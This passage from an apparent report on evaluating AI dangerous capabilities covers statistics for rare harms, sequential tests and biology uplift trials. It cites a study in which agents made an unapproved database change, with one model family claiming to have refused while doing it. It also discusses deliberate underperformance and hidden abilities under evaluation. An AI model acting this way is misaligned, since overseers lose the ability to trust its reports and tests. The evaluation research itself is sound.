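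Real tasks are rarely so clear-cut, and statisticians measure how much the task matters with a correlation $\rho$ between runs on the same task. It is 0 if the task makes no difference to the outcome and 1 if the task decides it completely. With $n$ runs in total and $m$ runs on each task, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

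Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, cites a correlation of 0.48 from ClawsBench, an earlier benchmark for office agents. At that value, 12 runs on one task are worth about 1.9 independent trials, and further runs on that task could never raise the total above 2.1. If a tester has time for 120 runs, 12 on each of 10 tasks would be worth about 19 trials, and 3 on each of 40 tasks about 61. Adding tasks is therefore usually more useful than adding runs, unless each task takes as long to build as Zero Energy, which took five months. Kaur treats the formula as an approximation and warns against putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the exact bounds, which require a whole number of independent trials.

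The number of tasks needed depends on how varied they are. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a main-conference paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when a finite set of tests can support a guarantee across several environments, and the number of tests required depends on a measure of how much the environments differ. In *Certifiable Evaluation*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues model each score as a combination of a few underlying abilities. They prove that, under this model, a benchmark with fewer tasks than abilities can't guarantee anything useful about unseen tasks. They found about eight such abilities in the scores of 157 public language models on 86 tasks. If hacking draws on a similar number of abilities, one network is far too few to test on.

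The tasks also have to resemble the ones the claim is about. Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from users of a chat service. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Kaur points out that these were ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the collections represent attackers, who matter for most claims about danger.

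Even a careful report can be hard to interpret if its unit of counting is unclear. Kaur's example is the 2023 report on Anthropic's Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Counting by prompt gives a rate between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those responses were judged more harmful. The rate per response matters because users receive responses, but readers can't calculate it from the published figures.

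Trials are also easy to miscount in expert probing. If a specialist tries a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last answer, Kaur counts them as one trial because the attempts aren't independent. A second trial would need a different specialist to start from the beginning. A developer who reported the hundred prompts as a hundred trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

### How much one run can miss

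Many testers run each agent task only a few times. To measure how much this misses, Khurdi gave nine models 20 tasks in simulated business software and ran most tasks 8 or 16 times. In one task, the agent had to stop before making a change that required a board's approval. After each run, a program compared the database with its original state to check whether the agent had done any damage. This tests propensity, but the arithmetic of repeated trials is the same for capability.

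No task led to damage on every run in Khurdi's main test, which covered three models he had set aside for it. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 made the unapproved change in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a tester who ran the task once would miss the problem 84% of the time, and one who ran it eight times would miss it about a quarter of the time. A tester would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

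Across the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage during development, a single run missed the damage 80% of the time on average. In the main test the average was 57.5%, but only five combinations produced damage, which Khurdi reports is too small a sample to confirm the development figure. The study is a single-author preprint that used one setting for the randomness of the models' output. The exact miss rates may not apply to other agents, but relying on one run is clearly risky for them too.

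Khurdi also found a scoring problem that more runs wouldn't fix. One family of models made the forbidden change while stating that it had refused, so a grader who read only the transcripts would have counted those runs as safe.

### A low rate is not absence

If each attempt at an attack has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who wants to rule out such an attack therefore has to show that the success rate is far below 0.1%.

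Suppose the attacker can make $N$ attempts, and the tester wants to show that the chance of even one success is below $q$. Each attempt must then succeed with probability less than $1-(1-q)^{1/N}$. Combining this with the upper bound for a test without successes gives the number of runs required:

$$n = N\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

With $q = 5\%$, the tester needs about 58 runs for every attempt the attacker can make. If the attacker can make 1,000 attempts, the tester needs about 58,000 runs, all without a success. At $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, the test would cost nearly $10 million. Even with $q = 50\%$, the tester needs more than four times as many runs as the attacker.

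When runs are expensive, repetition alone is an impractical way to rule out that a patient attacker would succeed. How far the failed runs got may be better evidence. A model that never gets past the third of 32 steps is probably much further from success than one that keeps failing at the last step, even though both have the same score. The tester also needs far fewer runs if the target's defenders would stop the attacker after a few attempts.

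### How far a clean result should change a belief

A bound shows which rates are hard to reconcile with the evidence. To find out how far the evidence should change somebody's mind, a tester can compare two specific possibilities. Let the model be dangerous if its rate of harmful outputs is $p_1$ and acceptable if the rate is a lower one, $p_0$. A clean result (no harmful output in $n$ trials) has probability $(1-p_1)^n$ in the first case and $(1-p_0)^n$ in the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

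$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n.$$

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is dangerous by $\Lambda$ gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

Kaur works this out for a test the size of AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, with rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. The dangerous model would produce a clean result 59% of the time and the acceptable one 77% of the time, so the ratio is

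$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.999}{0.9995}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77.$$

Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the test should lower their probability of danger from 50% to 44%. Such a test provides almost no evidence, even though a report that all 520 attacks failed would sound reassuring.

The same test is much more useful when the harm is more common. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, which would reduce the probability of danger from 50% to about 7%. The table gives Kaur's figures for the number of clean trials needed at different rates. The last two columns compare the dangerous rate with a rate half as high.

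| Dangerous rate | For a 95% upper bound at this rate | To divide the odds of danger by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so all eight are too small for any column of the table at rates of 0.1% or below. Kaur concludes that developers should stop enlarging such tests for rare harms and rely on other evidence.

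A single harmful output can be evidence for either the higher or the lower rate, depending on which two rates are compared. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful output in 520 trials gives a likelihood ratio of 1.54, which is modest evidence that the model has the higher, more dangerous rate. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same result gives a ratio of about 0.15, which is evidence for the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate should have produced about five harmful outputs. Both comparisons assume that the model's rate is above zero. If the question is whether the model can produce the output at all, one genuine success that the testers can reproduce is enough to show that it can.

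Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from a security company, APIsec, but readers can check the formulas, and Kaur says the mathematics isn't new. The harm rates are weaker because Kaur had to assume them. Few developers publish any, and nobody knows whether the dangerous rate for, say, help with a biological weapon is nearer 1% or 0.001%. The rates also describe how often a model with its safeguards on produces something harmful, not what the model is capable of.

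### Why a high success rate can be worthless

The rates in these formulas depend on the testers' method as well as on the model. A skilled team will get harmful outputs that a fixed list of prompts would not produce. Kaur therefore replaces $p_1$ and $p_0$ with $q_1$, the probability that the whole procedure finds harm in a dangerous model, and $q_0$, the probability that it reports harm in an acceptable one.

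If a team of experts runs campaigns that find harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one campaign that finds nothing gives a likelihood ratio of $0.1/0.9$, or 1 in 9. With Kaur's rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence.

Now take another team that also finds harm in 90% of dangerous models but reports it in 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because its scoring program accepts any confident answer. One clean campaign gives a ratio of $0.1/0.15$, or 2 in 3. Even after five independent clean campaigns, the ratio is only about 1 in 8, which is weaker evidence than one clean campaign by the first team. The second team's positive findings are almost no evidence of danger either, because it reports harm nearly as often in acceptable models. Both teams could truthfully claim a 90% success rate on dangerous models. How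 informative a procedure is depends on its power to discriminate, meaning how much its results differ between dangerous and acceptable models.

All four percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. Testers can estimate $q_1$ by trying the procedure on a model they know has the ability, such as one of the password-locked models Greenblatt and colleagues built. Kaur says developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them. The estimate will be too high if the model under test hides its ability better than the reference model does. Estimating $q_0$ is harder, because testers need a model they already know is acceptable.

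### Setting the test up in advance

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn the claim that a model lacks a capability into a formal test. The tester chooses a threshold success rate $p_0$ and assumes that the model's true rate is at least that high. The tester concludes that the rate is lower only if there are too few successes to fit that assumption. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the capability is absent, so a test with few trials leaves the question open instead of counting in the model's favour.

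A good test should also clear models whose success rate is acceptable. Suppose, for illustration, that a 10% success rate would be dangerous and a 2% rate would be acceptable. A tester could run the model 29 times and clear it only if it never succeeds. A model with a 10% rate would then pass less than 5% of the time, but one with a 2% rate would pass only 56% of the time. That 56% is the test's power, the probability that it clears an acceptable model. With 89 runs and up to four successes allowed, the power rises to 97%, and the dangerous model still passes less than 5% of the time.

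Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, in which the tester checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. In the same example, the tester starts with a likelihood ratio of 1. Each failure multiplies it by $0.90/0.98$, or about 0.92, and each success multiplies it by $0.10/0.02$, or 5. To keep both kinds of error near 5%, the tester clears the model when the ratio falls to 1/19 and stops without clearing it when the ratio reaches 19. Thirty-five failures in a row are enough to clear the model, and two successes in the first five runs are enough to end the test without clearing it.

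If the model's true rate is 2%, this test takes about 52 runs on average instead of 89. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar saving of up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. An unlucky sequence can last much longer, so the tester should set a maximum number of runs beforehand. The tester must also fix the stopping rule before the first run. A developer who tests until the results look good and then uses the formula for a fixed number of runs will clear dangerous models too often.

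Testing many capabilities creates more chances for error. If a model is dangerous in ten ways and each test has a 5% chance of missing one, the chance of missing at least one is about 40% when the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of tests, so each of the ten gets 0.5%. To show that the success rate is below 1%, a tester then needs 528 runs without a success per capability instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give Simes's less strict correction, which ranks the results and applies the strictest standard only to the strongest.

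These corrections matter when people use each finding separately, for example to remove a safeguard for biology but not for hacking. They aren't needed if the developer makes only the joint claim that the model lacks all ten capabilities and requires every test to pass. To make that claim wrongly, the developer would have to miss every capability the model has, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

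When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative results came from tests too small to support the accompanying policy claims, though the models may still lack the capabilities. The finding is plausible given how many runs a low threshold requires, but it probably hasn't had the scrutiny of a main-conference paper. ICML's website lists the paper the way it lists workshop items, such as *Contributed spotlights* (2026), rather than as a main-conference poster, and workshops usually review submissions more lightly.

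### When to act on an uncertain result

Even a well-designed test leaves some uncertainty, and the developer still has to do something. Let $P$ be the probability that the capability is present, after taking all the evidence into account. If the developer treats it as present and it isn't, the cost is $C_{\text{false}}$, for example from a needless delay. If the developer treats it as absent and it is present, the cost is $C_{\text{miss}}$. The expected cost of the first choice is $(1-P)\,C_{\text{false}}$ and that of the second is $P\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Treating the capability as present is therefore cheaper when

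$$P > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act as if the model has the capability whenever the probability that it does is above $1/(1+99)$, or 1%. The developer should therefore do so even when it is 98% likely that the model lacks the capability. So "we cannot rule it out" can justify adding safeguards even though it is a poor reason to believe that the capability exists.

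The rule also determines how much testing is enough. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a capability, and that a model with the capability would succeed in 10% of runs. The odds that the model has it are 1 to 4 before the test, and they have to fall to 1 to 99. Each failed run multiplies the odds by 0.9, so 31 failures in a row are enough. If a model with the capability would succeed in only 1% of runs, 320 failures in a row are needed.

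That calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but a shared fault could make them all fail. Suppose that, if the model has the capability, there is a 10% chance that poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance would spoil every run. A capable model would then fail the whole test at least 10% of the time, however long the test. The starting odds of 1 to 4 therefore can't fall below 1 to 40, a probability of about 2.4%, which is still above the 1% limit. More runs alone would never entitle the developer to treat the capability as absent, so the developer would do better to spend the money on checking the elicitation.

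People disagree about how bad each kind of error would be at least as much as they disagree about the evidence. Suppose two experts agree that the probability is 5%. One thinks a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which sets the limit at 1%, and wants to act. The other thinks it would be 9 times as bad, which sets the limit at 10%, and wants to go ahead. They will keep disagreeing about what to do unless more runs bring the probability below 1% or above 10%.

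The harm from a miss is hard to estimate because it depends on how many people would try to use the capability, how many would succeed and whether they could have used another model instead. If a comparable open-weight model is already available, withholding this one may prevent very little harm. A false alarm harms more than the developer's sales, since keeping a hacking model from the public also keeps it from companies that would have used it to find their own weaknesses. The developer bears much of the loss from a delay, while most of the harm from an attack falls on people who had no part in the decision. A developer left to choose its own ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm therefore has a reason to choose a low one.

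The ratio also depends on the response. Extra monitoring is a small burden, so it may be worthwhile at a probability of 0.1%, while cancelling a release might need 10% or more. Asking whether to "treat the capability as present" without naming the response combines decisions that need different limits. If a miss could kill millions of people, someone might set the ratio at 1 to 999,999, which makes the limit one in a million. No feasible test can show that the probability is that low, so the argument has to be about whether the threat model justifies the ratio.

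## Testing whether AI help changes what people can do

A model's high score on a biology test is weak evidence that it would help someone cause harm. The person might find the same information with a search engine, or might be unable to use what the model provides. To measure uplift, researchers compare people who have access to a model with similar people who don't.

Suppose a proportion $p_A$ of the people with AI complete a task, and a proportion $p_I$ of those with only the internet. Researchers express the uplift as a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio:

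$$p_A - p_I, \qquad \frac{p_A}{p_I}, \qquad \frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_I/(1-p_I)}.$$

If AI help raises the task completion rate from 20% to 50%, the difference is 30 percentage points, the ratio of the two rates is 2.5 and the odds ratio is 4. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates only when both rates are low, so readers who confuse the two can greatly overestimate an effect.

### How a controlled trial works

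In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit research group Active Site ran the largest public uplift trial in a physical biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The participants in a trial have to resemble the people the claim is about. Active Site recruited 153 adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so as a group they probably knew more biology than the general public.

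The comparison group needs the tools that people would have without AI. Otherwise, researchers would credit the model with help that a search engine could have given. Both groups in Active Site's trial could use search engines, online textbooks and videos, and could read discussion forums but not post questions. One group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The team blocked AI tools for the other group, including the AI summaries in search results. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using AI before the team formed the groups, so the course can't explain a difference between the groups.

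An independent statistician assigned participants to groups at random, using a public source of random numbers. If participants had chosen their own group, the most motivated might all have chosen AI and done better because of their motivation. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and the statistical analysis accounts for chance differences.

Participants worked on five tasks that together served as a proxy for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used harmless materials and kept the stages separate. It gave participants an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could try each task as often as they liked. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

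Scorers who know which participants had AI may judge them more generously, so two coordinators collected the samples under code numbers and mixed the groups before other staff measured them. The participants knew which group they were in, since there is no placebo for a chatbot, and this may have affected their effort and their opinions. During the trial, people without AI became more confident that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less confident that it had. Asking users how much AI helps them is therefore a poor substitute for a trial.

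Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the results can usually find some measure on which one group did better. Active Site registered its main measure before the trial and its statistical plan before learning who was in which group. It switched to a different significance test and lowered the success threshold for one task, but made both changes before it learned who had AI. The main analysis also included the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. Excluding them could have biased the comparison, because people might leave because the AI wasn't helping.

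### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI doing anything from cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

The group with AI did better on four of the five separate tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. The difference came closest to significance on a task that involved keeping cells alive and growing, which 68.8% of people with AI completed, against 55.3% without it. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference on this task was significant, with a p-value of 0.025. But the team had tested four tasks individually, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0125.

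AI seems to have helped people make partial progress. The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The exception was the last step of a task in which participants had to choose and join pieces of DNA.

To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI would make a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. However, they did this analysis after seeing the results, and five tasks are a small sample for estimating the effect on a typical one. Using the same model, they estimated the effect on the whole sequence of tasks at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so multiplying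 1.4 by itself for each stage would overstate it.

### What 76 people per group can detect

The trial was much too small to detect a modest improvement in a rare outcome. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_I(1-p_I) + p_A(1-p_A)\big]}{(p_A-p_I)^2}.$$

The term in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. The values of $z$ depend on the error rates the researchers will accept. For a 5% total chance of a false alarm across both directions, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), $z_\beta$ is 0.84, and for 95% power it is 1.64. The table gives the group size needed when 5% of people succeed without AI.

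| Success rate with AI | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 432 | 715 |
| 15% | 138 | 228 |
| 20% | 73 | 120 |
| 25% | 47 | 77 |

A study with about 76 people per group can reliably detect a rise from 5% to about 20%, but detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 430 per group. Hong and colleagues tested only for improvement, which reduces the 430 to about 340, still more than four times the number they had.

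The trial was less sensitive than the team had planned. The team had expected 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of those with it to complete the core tasks, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them, which would have meant a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

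The trial provides strong evidence against a dramatic effect. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the completion rate with AI is about 11.5%, so mid-2025 models almost certainly did not enable most novices like these to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. The trial can't rule out that the models doubled a low success rate. It also doesn't show that the tasks are beyond novices, since nine people completed them, five without AI.

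The trial's conditions also limit the conclusion. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone acting alone would have to get. This probably made completion rates in both groups higher than they would be outside the trial. The effect on uplift is less clear, because the trial didn't test whether AI helps people obtain equipment or set up a laboratory. The participants also never had to combine the stages into one continuous project.

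### Writing a protocol and carrying it out

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a much larger effect on planning. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

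Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 54% of the AI group had, or 2.7 times the share. AISI scored the protocols on a 10-point scale, on which anything below five lacks an essential component, and then had selected protocols tried in a laboratory to check the scoring. The article wrongly describes this as testing the ability in a real laboratory. It is evidence that the protocols could work, but not that the people who wrote them could carry them out.

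The small size of Active Site's trial doesn't fully explain the difference between the two results. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.7, about 19 of the 77 people with AI would have finished, but only four did. Even if it had multiplied the odds by 2.8, the bottom of AISI's interval, about 13 would have finished.

The fact that a protocol is only one step in a long process doesn't explain the gap by itself. Suppose AI makes people 2.7 times as likely to have a workable plan, and one in ten people with a workable plan can carry it out, whether or not they used AI. Then AI also makes people 2.7 times as likely to finish, although in both groups fewer people finish than have a workable plan.

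Planning may not have been what held people back. With eight weeks to search, the internet group could find published instructions and learn from failed attempts. People with AI requested their first materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct ones at similar rates. People who get a plan from a chatbot may also understand it less well than people who work it out themselves, and may be less able to notice or fix mistakes. Hands-on skill also matters. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a delicate task teaches things that text can't.

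The advice was also often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) re-examined the DNA task using the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Active Site had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials, and only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many had also requested incorrect materials, and some later used those instead. In their final attempt, only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore as high as 41%. The 29 may have been more skilled than the others, so correct advice wouldn't necessarily have brought everyone else up to 41%.

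Trials on a computer avoid the hands-on obstacles. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The design was weaker than Active Site's in some ways. Only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between having AI and not, and a few found some of the questions online. Those problems alone are still unlikely to explain an effect this large.

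In many of these tests, the models did better on their own than the novices using them. The novices may have been asking poor questions or rejecting good answers. A model that can answer the questions on a written test can greatly improve a person's score, since the person only has to copy the answers, but in a laboratory the person still has to do the physical work.

AISI has also reported that novices with access to AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It has not published the studies in detail, and the second finding could arise because more determined people both use AI more and succeed more often. In Active Site's trial, heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells, the only task on which enough people succeeded for the team to check.

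### No published trial with 2026 models

As of early December 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have tested whether 2026 models help novices in a physical laboratory, so the best available trial covers models that are more than a year old.

There is reason to expect a larger effect now. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the DNA task, and cope better with badly written questions. This removes one known cause of failure, but the larger effect remains a prediction until a new trial tests it. With the corrected advice, many more people might finish, or they might fail at the next stage.

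New tests of models without human users provide only indirect evidence. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) tests whether agents can interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. Gamow Labs tested whether agents can decide what to do next. In *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), the company gave agents the records from 20 points at which a real laboratory had made a decision, then scored the agents' choices against what the laboratory did. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the scoring criteria.

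The agents in the LabBench test interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the relevant knowledge. An experienced biologist might be able to supply such a hint but a novice probably couldn't, so the same model could be much more useful to the biologist. The test had only 20 tasks, each agent attempted each task once, and the laboratory's own decision may not always have been the best one.

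### Designing a better trial

A trial of newer models should be able to show either that uplift is worrying or that it is too small to matter. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for such trials in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They found nine earlier evaluations of harmful uplift. Four didn't disclose how many people took part, and only one of the nine had published its data.

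They recommend at least three groups: people without AI, people with AI, and AI working alone. The third group shows whether people with AI achieve more than the AI does alone or merely pass on its answers. This comparison works well for written tasks like those in Zhang and colleagues' study. In a physical laboratory, a model can't work alone without robots, so the comparison is possible only for the planning stages.

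Their main measure is $U$, the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. Before the trial, researchers should choose the smallest effect that would be a safety concern (they give $U \geq 5$ as an example) and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Such a high chance makes sense because missing a dangerous effect could be much worse than raising a false alarm.

A fivefold rise is too large to be a sensible default. The table above shows that, with a baseline of 5%, 77 people per group would be enough to detect a rise of that size with 95% power. Active Site's trial was therefore already almost exactly the recommended size, yet it would probably have missed a doubling. The highest ratio in Vaccaro and colleagues' own review is 2.5, and the evaluation that produced it contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

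The ratio of success rates with and without AI is of little use for estimating harm unless the baseline rate and the number of people who might try are known. If $N$ people try, AI adds about $N(p_A-p_I)$ successes, where $p_A$ is the success rate with AI and $p_I$ is the rate without it. If AI raises the success rate of 1,000 novices fivefold, from 0.01% to 0.05%, it adds an expected 0.4 successes. Raising the success rate of 100 skilled people from 40% to 60% is only a 1.5-fold increase, but it adds an expected 20 successes. The smallest effect of concern should therefore depend on how many extra successes would be intolerable.

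$U$ is infinite when nobody can do the task without AI and someone can do it with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign of a new capability that needs the highest level of scrutiny. This is reasonable, but a trial can only show that nobody in the comparison group succeeded, which may be due to chance. If the true success rate is 1% both with and without AI, a trial with 76 people per group has about a 25% chance of recording no successes without AI and at least one with it. Researchers should report the confidence interval before announcing a new capability.

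Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test for null results. Researchers start by assuming that the effect of AI is at least as large as a limit chosen in advance, and conclude that it is smaller only if the data contradict that assumption. Like Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test, this puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety.

Active Site's result shows why the limit matters. The top of its confidence interval for the ratio is 2.62, so we can conclude that the effect is less than fivefold, but not that it is less than twofold.

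The method they mention uses two one-sided tests, one to show that AI doesn't help too much and the other to show that it doesn't hinder too much. The second is unnecessary when the concern is harm, because it wouldn't be dangerous for AI to make attackers less effective. Suppose the true success rate is 5% in both groups and researchers want an 80% chance of showing that AI adds less than five percentage points. They would need about 235 people per group for the first test alone and about 325 for both.

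An eight-week laboratory trial with even 235 people per group would be very expensive. Researchers could get more information from each participant by using stages that more people can complete and by recording how far everyone gets. The difference Active Site saw in growing cells, 55% versus 69%, would take about 200 people per group to detect with 80% power. But better performance at one stage doesn't guarantee that more people will finish the whole task.

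Vaccaro and colleagues also want evidence that uplift on a safe proxy predicts uplift on the harmful task. In one part of their proposal, they ask for a model that explains more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks. In an appendix, they accept a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks, which explains only about 6% of the variation and is much too weak to support a claim of safety. Researchers also can't ethically measure uplift on the harmful task, so they have to check the proxy against other safe tasks and assume that the relationship holds for the harmful one.

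### When the users are experts

Experts already have the laboratory, materials and hands-on skill that a novice lacks, so a better design can lead directly to a working product. The clearest example is the AI-designed bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria, that CSIS describes. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, *Science*, August 2026) describes the project, which produced 16 viable phages from 285 genomes (King, 2025).

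These phages had hundreds of new mutations compared with the natural phage that the team used as a template. One used a component that had proved lethal when researchers tried to engineer it into the template phage by conventional methods. According to CAS, a chemistry information service, a mixture of the designed phages suppressed bacteria that had evolved resistance to the template, while a comparable mixture of natural phages did not.

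People with specialist knowledge made most of the decisions around the models. They chose a small, well-studied phage as the template, along with the bacterium it infects, and trained the models further on related genomes. They filtered the models' output using criteria based on the template (King, 2026), then had to make the most promising genomes, test them safely and work out why some succeeded. A novice given the same models would still lack most of what made the project work.

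The study shows what a skilled team achieved with AI, but it doesn't measure uplift, because no comparable team worked without AI. According to a review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of new research, the lack of explicit baselines makes the models' contribution hard to judge. If experts could have obtained 16 viable phages by cautiously changing the template, the models would have added little to the success rate, though the models' designs might still be more varied.

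A trial could test this by comparing genomes instead of people. AI models would design one set, experts using conventional methods would design another, and laboratory staff would test both without knowing which was which. Distinguishing the 5.6% success rate that King's team achieved from a rate of 1% would take about 230 designs per set, fewer than the team built. This assumes the designs are independent, so a trial would need more if many were close variants of each other.

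Extending the result to more dangerous viruses would be a projected claim. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Patrick Cai of the University of Manchester called the work an important milestone but noted that phage genomes are relatively small. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and researchers had confirmed that it worked. It also concluded that the barriers to turning a design into a physical product are shrinking.

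A robotic laboratory can replace some of the hands-on skill that experiments require. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed experiments for making a common laboratory protein, and Ginkgo's robots ran more than 36,000 of them. The cost of making the protein fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record. People chose the goal, set the limits and supplied the laboratory.

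The project's largest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access and data-analysis tools. But people improved two of the biological ingredients in the same round, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the AI. To separate the two effects, the team would have had to test the better ingredients with and without GPT-5's new tools.

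## Checking claims made by developers and in incident reports

Most people can't run a laboratory trial or build a cyber range, so they have to judge an account written by somebody else, often the company that sells the model. Developers usually publish their safety test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Readers can't repeat the tests, but they can check whether the results, if accurate, would support the developer's conclusion.

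### A checklist for reading a system card

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard is written for chemical and biological question sets, but much of it applies equally well to tests of hacking or AI research. The table summarizes its six groups of requirements.

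| Group | What a reader should look for |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat model behind the test; the results that would rule the capability in or out; a sample question with a response |
| Test construction and scoring | The number and type of questions; the source of the grading criteria and the checks on them; who or what did the grading, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test; the prompts, tools and other methods |
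| Model performance | Average or best scores; the number of runs and the uncertainty; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group were and how they performed, or a reason for having none and some other comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and its link to the results; findings that would overturn it, and whether the developer wrote them down in advance; predictions for the near future; the time allowed for interpretation before release; notable disagreements |

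A report can meet all of McCaslin and colleagues' requirements and still describe a bad test, because the requirements cover only the quality of the reporting. Some gaps are justified because the missing details could help an attacker. In these cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. A reader who finds a gap should look for such a statement before assuming that the developer had a bad reason for leaving the details out.

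The most useful item is probably the list of results that would rule the capability in or out, because without it a developer can present almost any score as reassuring.

### Applying the checklist to Claude Opus 5.5

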